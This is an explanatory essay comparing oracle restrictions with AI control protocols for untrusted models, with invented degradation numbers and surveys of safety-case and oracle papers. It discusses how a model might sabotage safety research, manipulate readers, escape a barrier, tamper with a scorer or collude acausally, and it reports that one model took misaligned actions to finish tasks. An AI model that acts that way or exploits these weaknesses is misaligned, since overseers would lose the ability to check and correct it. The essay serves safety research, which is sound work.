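# Oracle restrictions and control protocols: which degrades more gracefully as AI becomes more capable

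## Oracles, control and the untrusted research assistant

Oracle restrictions and control protocols are two kinds of safeguard for using an AI system that its developers do not trust. An oracle restriction limits what the system can do, in the extreme case to answering questions, and leaves everything else to people. A control protocol lets the system act but has other AI models and people check its work. The oracle idea is older and dates from when such systems were hypothetical. Both have since become practical matters because AI companies now use their strongest models for research, including AI safety research.

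Suppose a laboratory has a new training method that its researchers hope will make models honest, and they need to find out whether it works or only teaches models to hide their dishonesty better. This is alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The work is slow, and the laboratory has a model that does much of it better than most of the staff. But the laboratory cannot rule out that the model is working against it. Training may have left the model with goals of its own. It would then have reason to sabotage a method that exposes dishonesty, and a sabotaged experiment can look much like one that failed by chance.

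The case is close to present practice. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered how a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Staff were already using the model heavily for coding and data generation. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen that it was willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models, and added that staff were heavily using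 a newer, unreleased model.

An untrusted model is one capable enough that its developers cannot rule out that it is working against them, even if they think the risk is low. A model with no bad intentions can still be untrusted if its developers lack the evidence to show that. A trusted model is one that its developers are confident is not working against them. The difficulty is that trusted models are usually weaker, and laboratories use untrusted models because trusted ones can't do the research.

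### Two ways to use the same model

Suppose the laboratory uses its model as an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. A researcher pastes in the results of last night's training run and asks why honesty scores fell in long conversations. The model replies with two likely causes and an experiment that would tell them apart. It cannot run the experiment, so the researcher decides whether the idea is good, writes the code, runs it and comes back with the next question.

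The researcher here is the reader, the person who reads an oracle's answers and decides what to do with them. The barrier is the hardware, software and rules meant to make those answers the model's only channel to the world. For this laboratory, the barrier might consist of a machine with no network connection, an interface that passes only text, and a rule that nobody runs the model's code without reading it first.

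Under a control protocol, the same model works on the whole problem. It writes the honesty test, launches the training runs, reads the results, changes the code and starts again, perhaps overnight and in many copies at once. Trusted models and people check what it does. Unlike ordinary quality checks, which look for honest mistakes, the protocol should keep the work safe even if the untrusted model is working against the laboratory.

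The line between the two arrangements is blurry, because an oracle can answer with a program. The program is only text until somebody runs it, and then it acts with whatever access that person's machine has.

### Capability and affordance

The model has the same abilities in both arrangements, but its surroundings let it do different things. The field has one term for a model's abilities and another for what its surroundings allow.

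*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from recent philosophical work, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". A system that is capable of sabotage in this sense may or may not attempt it, and may not have the means available.

Those means are its affordances, the things a system's surroundings let it do, such as run code, send a message or use the internet. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, treat capability and affordance as independent quantities. In one of their examples, a trained chatbot stored on a disk that nobody has loaded keeps everything it has learned but can't use any of it. In another, a system is able to browse the web but has no internet connection. While a large language model trains on a fixed body of text, it can only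 output predictions of that text, even though the range of things it could do with the right tools may be growing fast. The laboratory's model on its isolated machine is similarly limited to putting words on one screen, even though it may be the most capable researcher in the building.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three sets of capabilities by the affordances they assume. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it might obtain. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it could find a calculator and get the sum right. Removing an affordance shrinks a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't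 change its absolute capabilities.

Some affordances let a system gain many more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares access to email, which lets a system communicate with outsiders, with access to cloud accounts and passwords, which lets it give itself computing resources or raise its own privileges. It recommends granting only the affordances that a task strictly needs, and it counts AI research and development among the high-stakes settings, alongside the military and critical infrastructure. It also distinguishes affordances from permissions, which are a system's authorisations to use what is available to it. An assistant may have a tool for running code but permission to use it on only one project. The distinction hardly matters for a strict oracle, which has neither the tool nor the permission.

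The idea of reachable capabilities complicates the picture of an oracle as having almost no affordances. Its reader has a keyboard, a network connection and colleagues. Anything the reader might do on the oracle's advice is, strictly speaking, within the oracle's reach. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances, and the best-known objection to oracles is that a sufficiently persuasive one would always succeed in doing so.

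### Where the oracle idea comes from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site much used by AI safety researchers. Later work goes back to *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which starts from the premise that machine intelligence need not stop at the human level. A system far beyond that level would have great power to steer the future by its own goals, which could be flawed. Ensuring in general that they are not had proved harder than people expected. The paper therefore examines whether it is at least possible to make a safe AI that acts in the world only by answering questions.

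They examined physical confinement, the danger that the oracle would win over its keepers, which questions are safe to ask, and ways of shaping the oracle's goals. Each method had considerable difficulties. They concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

The hopeful half of this verdict rests on the fact that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) concludes that researchers might therefore safely ask an oracle about the hard problems of designing AI systems that act on their own, an idea that preceded the laboratory's plan by some years. The paper suggests that developers could restrict the oracle further by allowing only "yes" or "no" answers, or by resetting it after each question so that it cannot manipulate a user over a long series of replies.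 It also warns that oracles for a single subject carry risks despite their limited abilities, since a larger AI system might exploit their flaws to manipulate the person using them.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) takes from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom the point that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims differ from those of its users. It adds that even an honest oracle can change an outcome by predicting it. If an oracle predicts that a line of research will fail, the laboratory's staff may drop it, and nobody will learn whether the prediction was right.

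Today's most prominent oracle proposal is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. It would combine a model of the world, which generates theories to explain data, with a component that answers questions from those theories, and it would have no goals. The laboratory instead has a general-purpose model that is limited to answering questions only because its engineers have withheld tools, which they could supply tomorrow.

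*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws a distinction that helps to separate oracle restrictions from control protocols. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Some of these arguments rest on limits that designers impose from outside, such as a missing network connection or a short list of approved tools. Others rest on the system's own inability to do something, or on its habit of refusing. Oracle restrictions are outside limits, which makes them attractive as models improve, because an inability can vanish with the next round of training, while a missing network connection still constrains the model as long as the barrier holds. The paper calls these outside limits "control-based", which is confusing because researchers who work on AI control usually mean checking an untrusted model.

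### What control assumes

A control protocol allows for the possibility that the untrusted model is hostile. It assumes that the trusted models are not working against the laboratory, and that they and the human overseers would catch enough of what a hostile model might do. How safe the second assumption is depends on the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the untrusted model is than its overseers.

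Neither assumption can be taken for granted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists the monitoring of smarter, untrusted systems by people and weaker, relatively trusted systems as a subject for further research. It describes the lack of verified alignment in the overseeing AIs as a core gap, and one that matters more as developers hand safety oversight itself to AI. Calling a system "trusted" is therefore also a judgement about evidence, which can be wrong.

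### Where the two overlap

Few developers use only one of the two safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals as the company's current protections. Stix and colleagues likewise recommend both constraining a system's effect on its surroundings and having people and AI monitor it strictly. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege (an agent gets no more access than its task requires) and human oversight. Combining the safeguards makes sense because monitors have far less to check when a model can access only one project than when it has unrestricted internet access.

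Oracle setups can also include the kind of checking used in control protocols. Whoever reads an oracle's answers already checks them to some extent, and the laboratory should have a trusted model review each answer first. An oracle can also help with the checking. Casper and Mindermann describe how a system like Scientist AI could estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action breaks a safety rule, and block the action if necessary.

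A comparison of pure types would therefore describe almost nobody. It is more useful to ask what each arrangement mainly relies on, and one way to find out is to imagine removing a part and ask whether the laboratory would still use the model. If the trusted model that screens the oracle's answers broke down for a week, the researchers would probably carry on and read the answers more carefully. If they found that the isolated machine had been online all along, they would stop at once, because the oracle arrangement relies first on isolation and then on the reader's judgement. The arrangement for a model that runs its own experiments relies mainly on its checkers. Its engineers could give the model access to one more database without much alarm, but they could not keep using it without the checkers.

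Companies also rely on evidence that their models have no dangerous goals, as Anthropic does in its reports. Oracle restrictions and control protocols don't provide that evidence. They are safeguards in case it is wrong.

An arrangement can also change type without anyone deciding that it should. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push developers towards granting broader affordances. In a laboratory, for example, staff might find that an oracle's code is nearly always good, but that reading it takes hours while a competitor is ahead. After some months, they might start copying the code into their systems and running it unread. They would then have an unchecked agent at work in those systems, even though the machine that produced the code still had no network connection.

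## What it means for a safeguard to degrade gracefully

Most safeguards rest on assumptions that a capable enough system could break. A laboratory choosing between an oracle restriction and a control protocol therefore needs to know how well each works on its present model, what happens to each as models improve, and whether any protection is left once an assumption has failed. The vocabulary for describing this comes from engineers, who have dealt with the same problem in computers, aircraft and power stations for decades.

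### Fault tolerance, fail-safe design and cliff edges

A fault-tolerant system keeps working normally when some of its parts fail. A bank might keep its records on three computers, so that one can break down without customers noticing. This works only if no more computers fail at once than the designers assumed. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful degradation via versions*, point out that such assumptions are sometimes wrong, and that the whole system may then become unavailable. They recommend graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance, and set out what a system should still do after its assumptions have failed. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, had already given programmers a formal way to write this down, as a family of specifications in which a program's guarantees are stronger when more of its constraints hold.

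Some computer scientists also allow for parts that behave as if they were hostile. In a "Byzantine" fault, a computer may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. The working computers need to agree on what a sender sent, and no method can guarantee this if a third or more of the machines are faulty, such as three in a network of nine. Vaidya, in *Degradable Agreement in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, designed a protocol that gives full agreement up to a certain number of faults and a weaker form beyond it.

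Aircraft designers assume that parts will fail. *AC 25.1309-1A*, a 1988 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists principles of fail-safe design. They include safety margins for unforeseen conditions, warnings when something has failed, crew procedures for after a failure, and built-in limits on the damage a failure can do.

The opposite of graceful degradation is what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a cliff edge effect, in which a small change in one condition abruptly puts a nuclear plant into a severely abnormal state. According to SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), the industry learned from the Fukushima Daiichi accident that plants need design margins large enough to avoid cliff edges, and that it is important to keep the layers of protection independent of one another.

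### Four measures

For an AI safeguard, the condition that changes is the system's capability. Let P(c) be the share of harmful attempts the safeguard stops when a system with capability c makes the best attempts it can. Four measures describe how the safeguard degrades.

The onset is the capability level at which the safeguard's protection, P(c), starts to fall. The safety margin is the gap between the present model's capability and the onset. The steepness of the fall is how much protection the safeguard loses with each further increase in capability. The residual protection is the share of attempts that the safeguard still stops after the fall.

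The remaining measure, visibility, is whether developers can see the fall in time to act. This is hard because a checker that misses an act of sabotage doesn't record the miss. In the IAEA's glossary, an undetected degradation in part of a safety layer is a "latent weakness". *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) warns that people might recognise a loss of control only when containing the system is already difficult or impossible.

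How quickly people must act depends on the harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes within the window needed to prevent serious harm. That window can be short even when the system isn't hostile. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the episode to show that one accepted change can do severe damage under ordinary oversight.

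### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two safeguards both stop 99% of harmful attempts today, and the system makes 100 such attempts at each step in capability. The first, a sloping safeguard, loses four percentage points with each step. The second, a cliff-edge safeguard, stays at 99% for five steps and then drops to 20%. These numbers are invented.

| Step in capability | Sloping safeguard stops | Cliff-edge safeguard stops | Total let through, sloping | Total let through, cliff-edge |
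|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 99% | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 91% | 99% | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 87% | 99% | 28 | 4 |
| 4 | 83% | 99% | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 79% | 99% | 66 | 6 |
| 6 | 75% | 20% | 91 | 86 |
| 7 | 71% | 20% | 120 | 166 |

If the laboratory knows when the cliff-edge safeguard's performance will drop sharply and will stop at step 5, it should choose that safeguard, which lets through 6 attempts, while the sloping safeguard lets through 66. If it continues to step 7, the sloping safeguard is the better choice. The laboratory may not be able to stop at an exact step, because a new model can be several steps better than the last. A jump from step 4 to step 7 would take the sloping safeguard from 83% to 71% and the cliff-edge safeguard from 99% to 20%.

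Adding up the failures makes sense only if the laboratory can recover from each one. Suppose one successful attempt would be a disaster, and the system gets ten independent tries. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts has a 0.99^10, or about 90%, chance of stopping all ten. For the sloping safeguard, that chance has fallen to 60% by step 1, 25% by step 3 and 9% by step 5. A decline that looks gentle per attempt can therefore leave very little protection against a persistent system. In this case, the sloping safeguard's main advantage is the warning it gives.

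To get that warning, the laboratory also has to test the safeguard, for example by planting harmful attempts of its own and counting how many the safeguard stops. With only 20 planted attempts, a safeguard that had slipped to 95% would still stop all of them about 36% of the time. With several hundred, the staff would probably notice the decline. No amount of this testing would show that the cliff edge was near, because the results at step 5 would look just like today's. To see that, the laboratory would have to measure the model's capabilities and know which of them the safeguard depends on.

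I would then matter a great deal what the laboratory does with a bad result.

 

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a possible safety argument for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The argument covers three months, but only for one version of the model with fixed software and permissions around it. If any of these changes, the company repeats its tests. Until the agent passes, it may propose code but not add it to the product. The fallback for this controlled agent is therefore close to an oracle restriction.

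### Absolute and relative assumptions

An absolute assumption is about what a system can do against a fixed obstacle, such as "the model cannot find a flaw in this interface". Whether it is true doesn't depend on who is watching. (Sharkey and colleagues use "absolute" in a slightly different sense when they write about "absolute capabilities".) A relative assumption compares the system with its overseer, as in "the model cannot write sabotage that our trusted model would miss".

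Absolute and relative assumptions fail under different conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the untrusted model is at level 3, its checker is at level 1, and the interface is secure against anything below level 5. A year later the model has reached level 6 and a new checker level 4. The absolute assumption about the interface has failed, but the capability gap is still two levels, so the relative assumption may well still hold. A relative assumption can also fail when the model hasn't improved, for example if the laboratory switches to a cheaper checker or gives its reviewers twice as much to read.

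Oracle restrictions and control protocols each depend on both the AI's absolute ability and its ability relative to whoever checks its work. The barrier around an oracle has to withstand a system of a given ability, and the reader has to be able to judge the oracle's answers. A control protocol depends heavily on the capability gap between the untrusted model and its checkers, but the checkers must also run on machines that the model can't tamper with.

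Barrett and colleagues tried to remove a relative assumption that their example had inherited from a Google DeepMind safety case. The safety case assumed that oversight good enough for human employees would also be good enough for an AI, but nobody had quantified this assumption and no measurement could count against it. They instead required the checks to catch a stated share of attempts by a stated kind of adversary, with a tolerable rate of false alarms. Under their scheme, every change goes through several tools with different blind spots, on systems the agent cannot reach, so no reviewer has to outsmart the agent.

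This is an improvement, but the share of attempts caught still depends on how capable the adversary is. The company gains a number that its testers can track from one model to the next. The example is also only a design, and there is no evidence yet that the checks would meet their targets.

### Why usefulness has to be equal

A laboratory could stop every harmful attempt, at any level of capability, by switching the model off. This would score perfectly on all four measures, but the model would do no research. To be fair, we therefore have to compare how much protection each safeguard gives for the same amount of research.

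Suppose that the isolated model helps researchers finish ten experiments a month, and that the same model finishes forty when it runs them itself under a control protocol. If the laboratory needs forty, it will have to give the isolated model more tools or have its staff read the answers faster, and the comparison should use the protection that remains after those changes. If ten are enough, the laboratory can instead slow the controlled model down, giving its checkers four times as long for each experiment.

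### Rating safety arguments by scalability

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic attempt to rate arguments that AI is safe by how well they would hold up as systems improved. They borrowed the safety case from older industries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

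Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four categories. An inability argument is that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A control argument is that the measures around the system would prevent it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. A deference argument relies on the word of an AI adviser that people have good reason to believe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in that order as systems become more capable. The categories also depend on one another. For example, a control argument that relies on a watchdog model needs a trustworthiness argument for the watchdog.

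The paper rates each argument's scalability as weak, moderate or strong. A moderate rating means the argument could cover AI systems that automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one or more of the ten largest economies. A strong rating means it could cover systems that are collectively superhuman, whose output people cannot consistently and reliably evaluate. Anything less than moderate is weak. The paper rates inability arguments as weak because a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

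Both safeguards compared here fall under "control" in this scheme. The paper's "isolation", which leaves a system only a few well-monitored channels to the world, is close to an oracle restriction, and its "monitoring" uses watchdog models as a control protocol does. Control arguments in general are rated moderate to strong, but monitoring is rated only weak to moderate because people will struggle to check work that they can't easily evaluate. The appendix rates isolation "weak" in its summary of ratings but "moderate" in the heading above the explanation. "Weak" fits the explanation, which is that isolated systems cannot automate half of cognitive tasks because most such tasks require interacting with the world.

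A fair comparison must take usefulness into account, but these ratings combine loss of usefulness with loss of protection, so they don't show that monitoring protects for longer than isolation. Monitoring is marked down because its protection may fail, while isolation is marked down because an isolated system is less useful. Even a box that no system could ever escape would get the same rating as isolation, for the same reason.

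The ratings also cover only one of the four measures. Each marks roughly how capable an AI can become before an argument is too weak to rely on, which is close to the onset. They don't show whether protection then falls slowly or all at once, or how much is left.

Other parts of the paper help supply the missing measures. Developers can show a margin of safety by testing a system on easier versions of a dangerous task, or on its component parts. A system that fails even the easy versions is probably far from the onset. A cliff-edge safeguard needs this kind of test, but the results can mislead if a model hides its abilities or if better supporting software later makes it more capable.

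The paper's discussion of fault tolerance suggests that redundancy can affect how steeply and how visibly a safeguard degrades. A car with a separate brake on each wheel can still stop when one brake fails. Similarly, if several AI systems monitor one another and misbehave independently, developers who expand deployment in stages can see misbehaviour become more frequent before enough failures coincide to cause a catastrophe. But if the systems share a weakness or coordinate, they may all fail together without warning. Adding a second checker therefore makes a safeguard degrade more gracefully only if the two checkers tend to miss different things.

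### Safety cases in 2025 and 2026

Later work has largely kept these categories. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the first three. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats them as stages and notes that researchers had already published sketches of inability and control cases. It gives the first detailed sketch for the next stage, trustworthiness.

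*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about inability and control arguments. It argues that both will eventually fail because they require a system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. A control argument needs a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to find attacks at least as good as the system's own. That becomes hard to justify once the system is comparable to human experts. Clymer and colleagues had raised the same worry, but only for superhuman systems. They pointed out that a red team knows the countermeasures, can try repeatedly, and can use AI itself. The two papers disagree about how capable a system must be before this problem begins, and neither has measurements that would settle it.

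Reviewers have since found that even the boundary between the categories is unreliable. Google DeepMind presented its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an inability argument, on the grounds that the model was not stealthy or situationally aware enough to cause severe harm in secret. Barrett and colleagues reply that it was a control argument, because it assumed the company's own oversight, which customers who buy the model do not get. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are working to build one of the capabilities that would invalidate the argument. It recommends that a safety case state in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate it, which would give developers a warning like those aircraft designers build in.

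Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases mostly argue, once a model is finished, that it is safe to deploy, whereas in older industries a safety case accompanies a system from the start of its development until its retirement. This matters for degradation because an argument about one model at one moment is little evidence about the next model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that the older methods don't transfer easily because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and a supplier may update the model without telling the companies that use it.

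By August 2026, Barrett and colleagues thought inability arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They also knew of no alignment-based safety case that a company buying a model could rely on instead. Those companies have to build their own control cases, so they depend on restrictions and checks, and nobody has yet measured when these begin to degrade as AI becomes more capable.

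## Why some restrictions are said to hold at any level of intelligence

An ideal safeguard would never start to weaken, however capable the system became. Some researchers think a strict enough oracle restriction comes near this ideal, because a system can't use options that the restriction has taken away. Similarly, a world chess champion and a beginner play the same move when only one is legal.

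### The absent-option argument

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. A system can choose only among the options it has.
2. The restriction removes every dangerous option.
3. Greater intelligence does not bring the removed options back.

If these are all true, the system cannot do anything dangerous at any level of capability.

It is hard to dispute that a system can choose only among its options, however capable it is. The claim that a restriction removes every dangerous option is also stated without reference to capability, but whether it is true depends on capability, because an option that is harmless when one system uses it can be dangerous when another does. Suppose the laboratory lets its model only name one of 50 approved scripts, which the staff then run. A weak model that picks badly wastes some computer time. A far more capable one might identify a script that would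 do serious damage if run at a particular moment. The people who approved the scripts would have had to foresee much more for the same list to be safe with the more capable model.

The argument's only explicit claim about capability is that intelligence doesn't restore missing options. This is true as long as the restriction doesn't depend on anything the system can influence, but it fails if the system can find a flaw in the barrier or persuade the person reading its output to give it more options. Whether the system can do either is a question of fact, and the argument assumes that it can't.

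Suppose the staff draw up a list of permitted answers, and let V(a) be how well things turn out for the laboratory if they act on answer a. However capable or hostile the oracle is, the outcome is never worse than the lowest V(a) on the list. Greater intelligence makes a hostile oracle better at finding the worst answer, but it can't make that answer any worse. If the list holds 32 harmless experiments, for example, the oracle can waste a few weeks at most. But if one of them would ruin the laboratory's systems, a capable hostile oracle will choose it. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the staff know V for every answer on the list.

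In some cases no list can keep the helpful answers and drop the harmful ones. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* proves this for a class of games in which a defender's loss is an attacker's gain and both can read the AI's advice. If the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker who is at least as good at calculating can use it to work out his. The proof holds however capable the AI is, so a more capable AI could not avoid the problem by wording its advice differently. The laboratory would have to control who reads the answers.

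### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set out two designs meant to be safe at any level of intelligence. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release. Such an oracle will always choose an output that frees it. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic because nobody knows how capable AI will become or how easily its answers could manipulate people, and a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. They also assume, however, that the barrier containing the oracle is perfect.

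The low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a short list of permitted answers that excludes the dangerous output. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". With n bits, the oracle can choose among 2^n answers, so five bits allow 32 answers and ten allow 1,024. For questions that need free text, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. That length doesn't depend on how intelligent the oracle is, since a sentence that would persuade a given reader exists whether or not any system can find it. But to estimate it, people would have to know what a far more intelligent system could do with a few words.

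The oracle must also be rewarded for answering well. In one of the paper's examples, the oracle is asked which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week. If it picks the company that finishes in place r out of m, its reward is (m − r)/(m − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. Research projects are harder to score because nobody knows how the rejected ones would have gone. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a random project from the list, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The laboratory could choose among 32 planned experiments this way if it had the resources to run two each time.

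The oracle's reward must depend on a single answer, and the oracle must not care about the combined effect of many answers. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with two oracles. Suppose the staff are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The two halves can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, and nobody has checked whether those combinations are safe.

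If the staff can judge the two halves only together, each oracle can supply part of a dangerous message, and both benefit from the release that follows. The staff can remove this danger by checking the first half and rewarding the oracle for it before they ask for the second. The design therefore works best for questions that break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

Research questions seldom stand alone, and the information in their answers adds up quickly. A thousand linked questions at five bits each let through 5,000 bits, enough for 625 characters of text at eight bits each, or about a hundred words. The oracle would not need to spell out a message, though. If each answer settles one detail of a new training method, the thousand answers together select one of 2^5,000 possible methods, which the staff then build. Their check of the 32 possible answers to each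 question does not cover the finished method.

For a single question, the low-bandwidth oracle's safety comes from its limited options. Over a long project, it also depends on the oracle's motives, because the oracle must care only about its current answer, which is an awkward assumption to make about an untrusted model.

Wiping the oracle's memory between questions might not be enough. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, a post on LessWrong, argues that many low-bandwidth oracles could cooperate without communicating. Each would reason that the others think as it does, and would contribute a small part of a more powerful AI that none of them could describe alone. This is speculative, and there is no experimental evidence for or against it. But only a very capable system could predict its counterparts this well, so the design's safety may depend more on the oracle's intelligence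 than it appears to.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle can still give any answer, including a dangerous one, but the design is meant to ensure that it gains nothing by giving dangerous answers. Usually, people read the answer only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, a random draw triggers an "erasure", and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic scorer later compares that answer with what happened in the world and rewards the oracle accordingly.

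The scorer uses a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports what it really expects. A simple one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. Suppose a model's honesty score next month will be either 60 or 80, with equal probability. An answer of 70 is off by 10 either way, so its expected score is −100. An answer of 80 scores 0 half the time and −400 the other half, so its expected score is −200.

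Now let ε be the chance of an erasure and S the scoring rule. The oracle's expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erasure] + (1 − ε) × 0

The oracle can influence a reader only in the second term, where its reward is always zero. In the first term nobody reads the answer, so F cannot depend on o. The oracle therefore maximizes its reward by making o its best estimate of what F would be if nobody saw the answer, which is why the design is called counterfactual. The derivation doesn't depend on how intelligent the oracle is; a more capable one makes better estimates. The size of ε doesn't affect the best answer either, although a small ε gives the oracle little feedback to learn from.

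Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a toy problem in which a very small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erased episodes, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. In the others, investors and customers reacted to the forecast, and a company earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company with an undisturbed profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on the forecasts that people saw, because even a perfectly trained oracle would predict 6 for a company that went on to earn 7.8.

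The experiment shows that a network can learn to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecasts, and that these forecasts can be wrong when people do read them. It provides no evidence about manipulation, because a network this small could not manipulate anyone.

The design also depends on what people do after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment without having read the forecast, or the forecast can't be scored. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

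Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids real erasures by having the oracle plan as if its users always saw a blank screen. The oracle then never observes what people do after a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. His version has the same problem with second oracles.

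### Whether the scorer is safe

Armstrong and O'Rourke state that the derivation depends on the oracle being unable to manipulate the automatic scorer. No person sees the answer in an erased episode, but the scorer does, and the oracle has something to gain only in these episodes.

The condition is more plausible for some questions than for others. If the answer is a number and the scorer subtracts it from another number, the oracle can manipulate little except the source of the true value. If the answer is a plan for an experiment, another AI model would probably have to judge whether the plan is good. The safeguard then depends on the capability gap between the oracle and its judge, which is the kind of relative assumption that oracle restrictions seemed to avoid. The random draw also needs protection, because an oracle that could prevent erasures would raise its score by doing so. Under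 the squared-error rule, an erased answer nearly always scores below zero, while an answer that people read scores exactly zero.

In an online discussion, *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asked how anyone would build a scorer and containment that were secure against a superintelligence. Another did not guarantee security at every level of intelligence, but replied that a contest then under way was partly about this question and that people still had to work out at what level of capability counterfactual oracles would be both safe and useful.

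Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle wants reward and values escape only as a way to get it. If training has left the laboratory's model with some other goal, such as seeing a certain research programme fail, a reward of zero gives it no reason to hold back in the episodes that people read. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly argues that calling a system an oracle leaves much about its motives unsettled. The system may or may not weigh the effect of today's prediction on later ones. It may consider only what its prediction causes, or it may also reason about other systems that think as it does. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that a system that reasons about others in this way would defeat both the counterfactual and the low-bandwidth designs.

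### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke begin with an oracle that already wants to escape, but Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would rather not create one. In *The Scientist AI*, they argue that agency rests on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees, and they propose limiting the first two while pursuing intelligence.

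Bengio, Richardson and colleagues made the formal argument in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They contrast their approach with earlier oracle research, which tried to contain a finished superintelligence. They instead aim to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. They are concerned that systems trained to imitate people and to optimise for outcomes may quietly acquire goals that nobody intended, as LawZero explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

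The design centres on a predictor that takes a question and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from fixed starting beliefs and fixed data. Before training, the developers enter direct measurements and proved theorems into the data as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said something. For instance, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but would not include that claim as a fact. The predictor then has to explain why people say such things, and the developers hope it will not learn to say them itself. The same applies to text in which people express a wish for power or survival.

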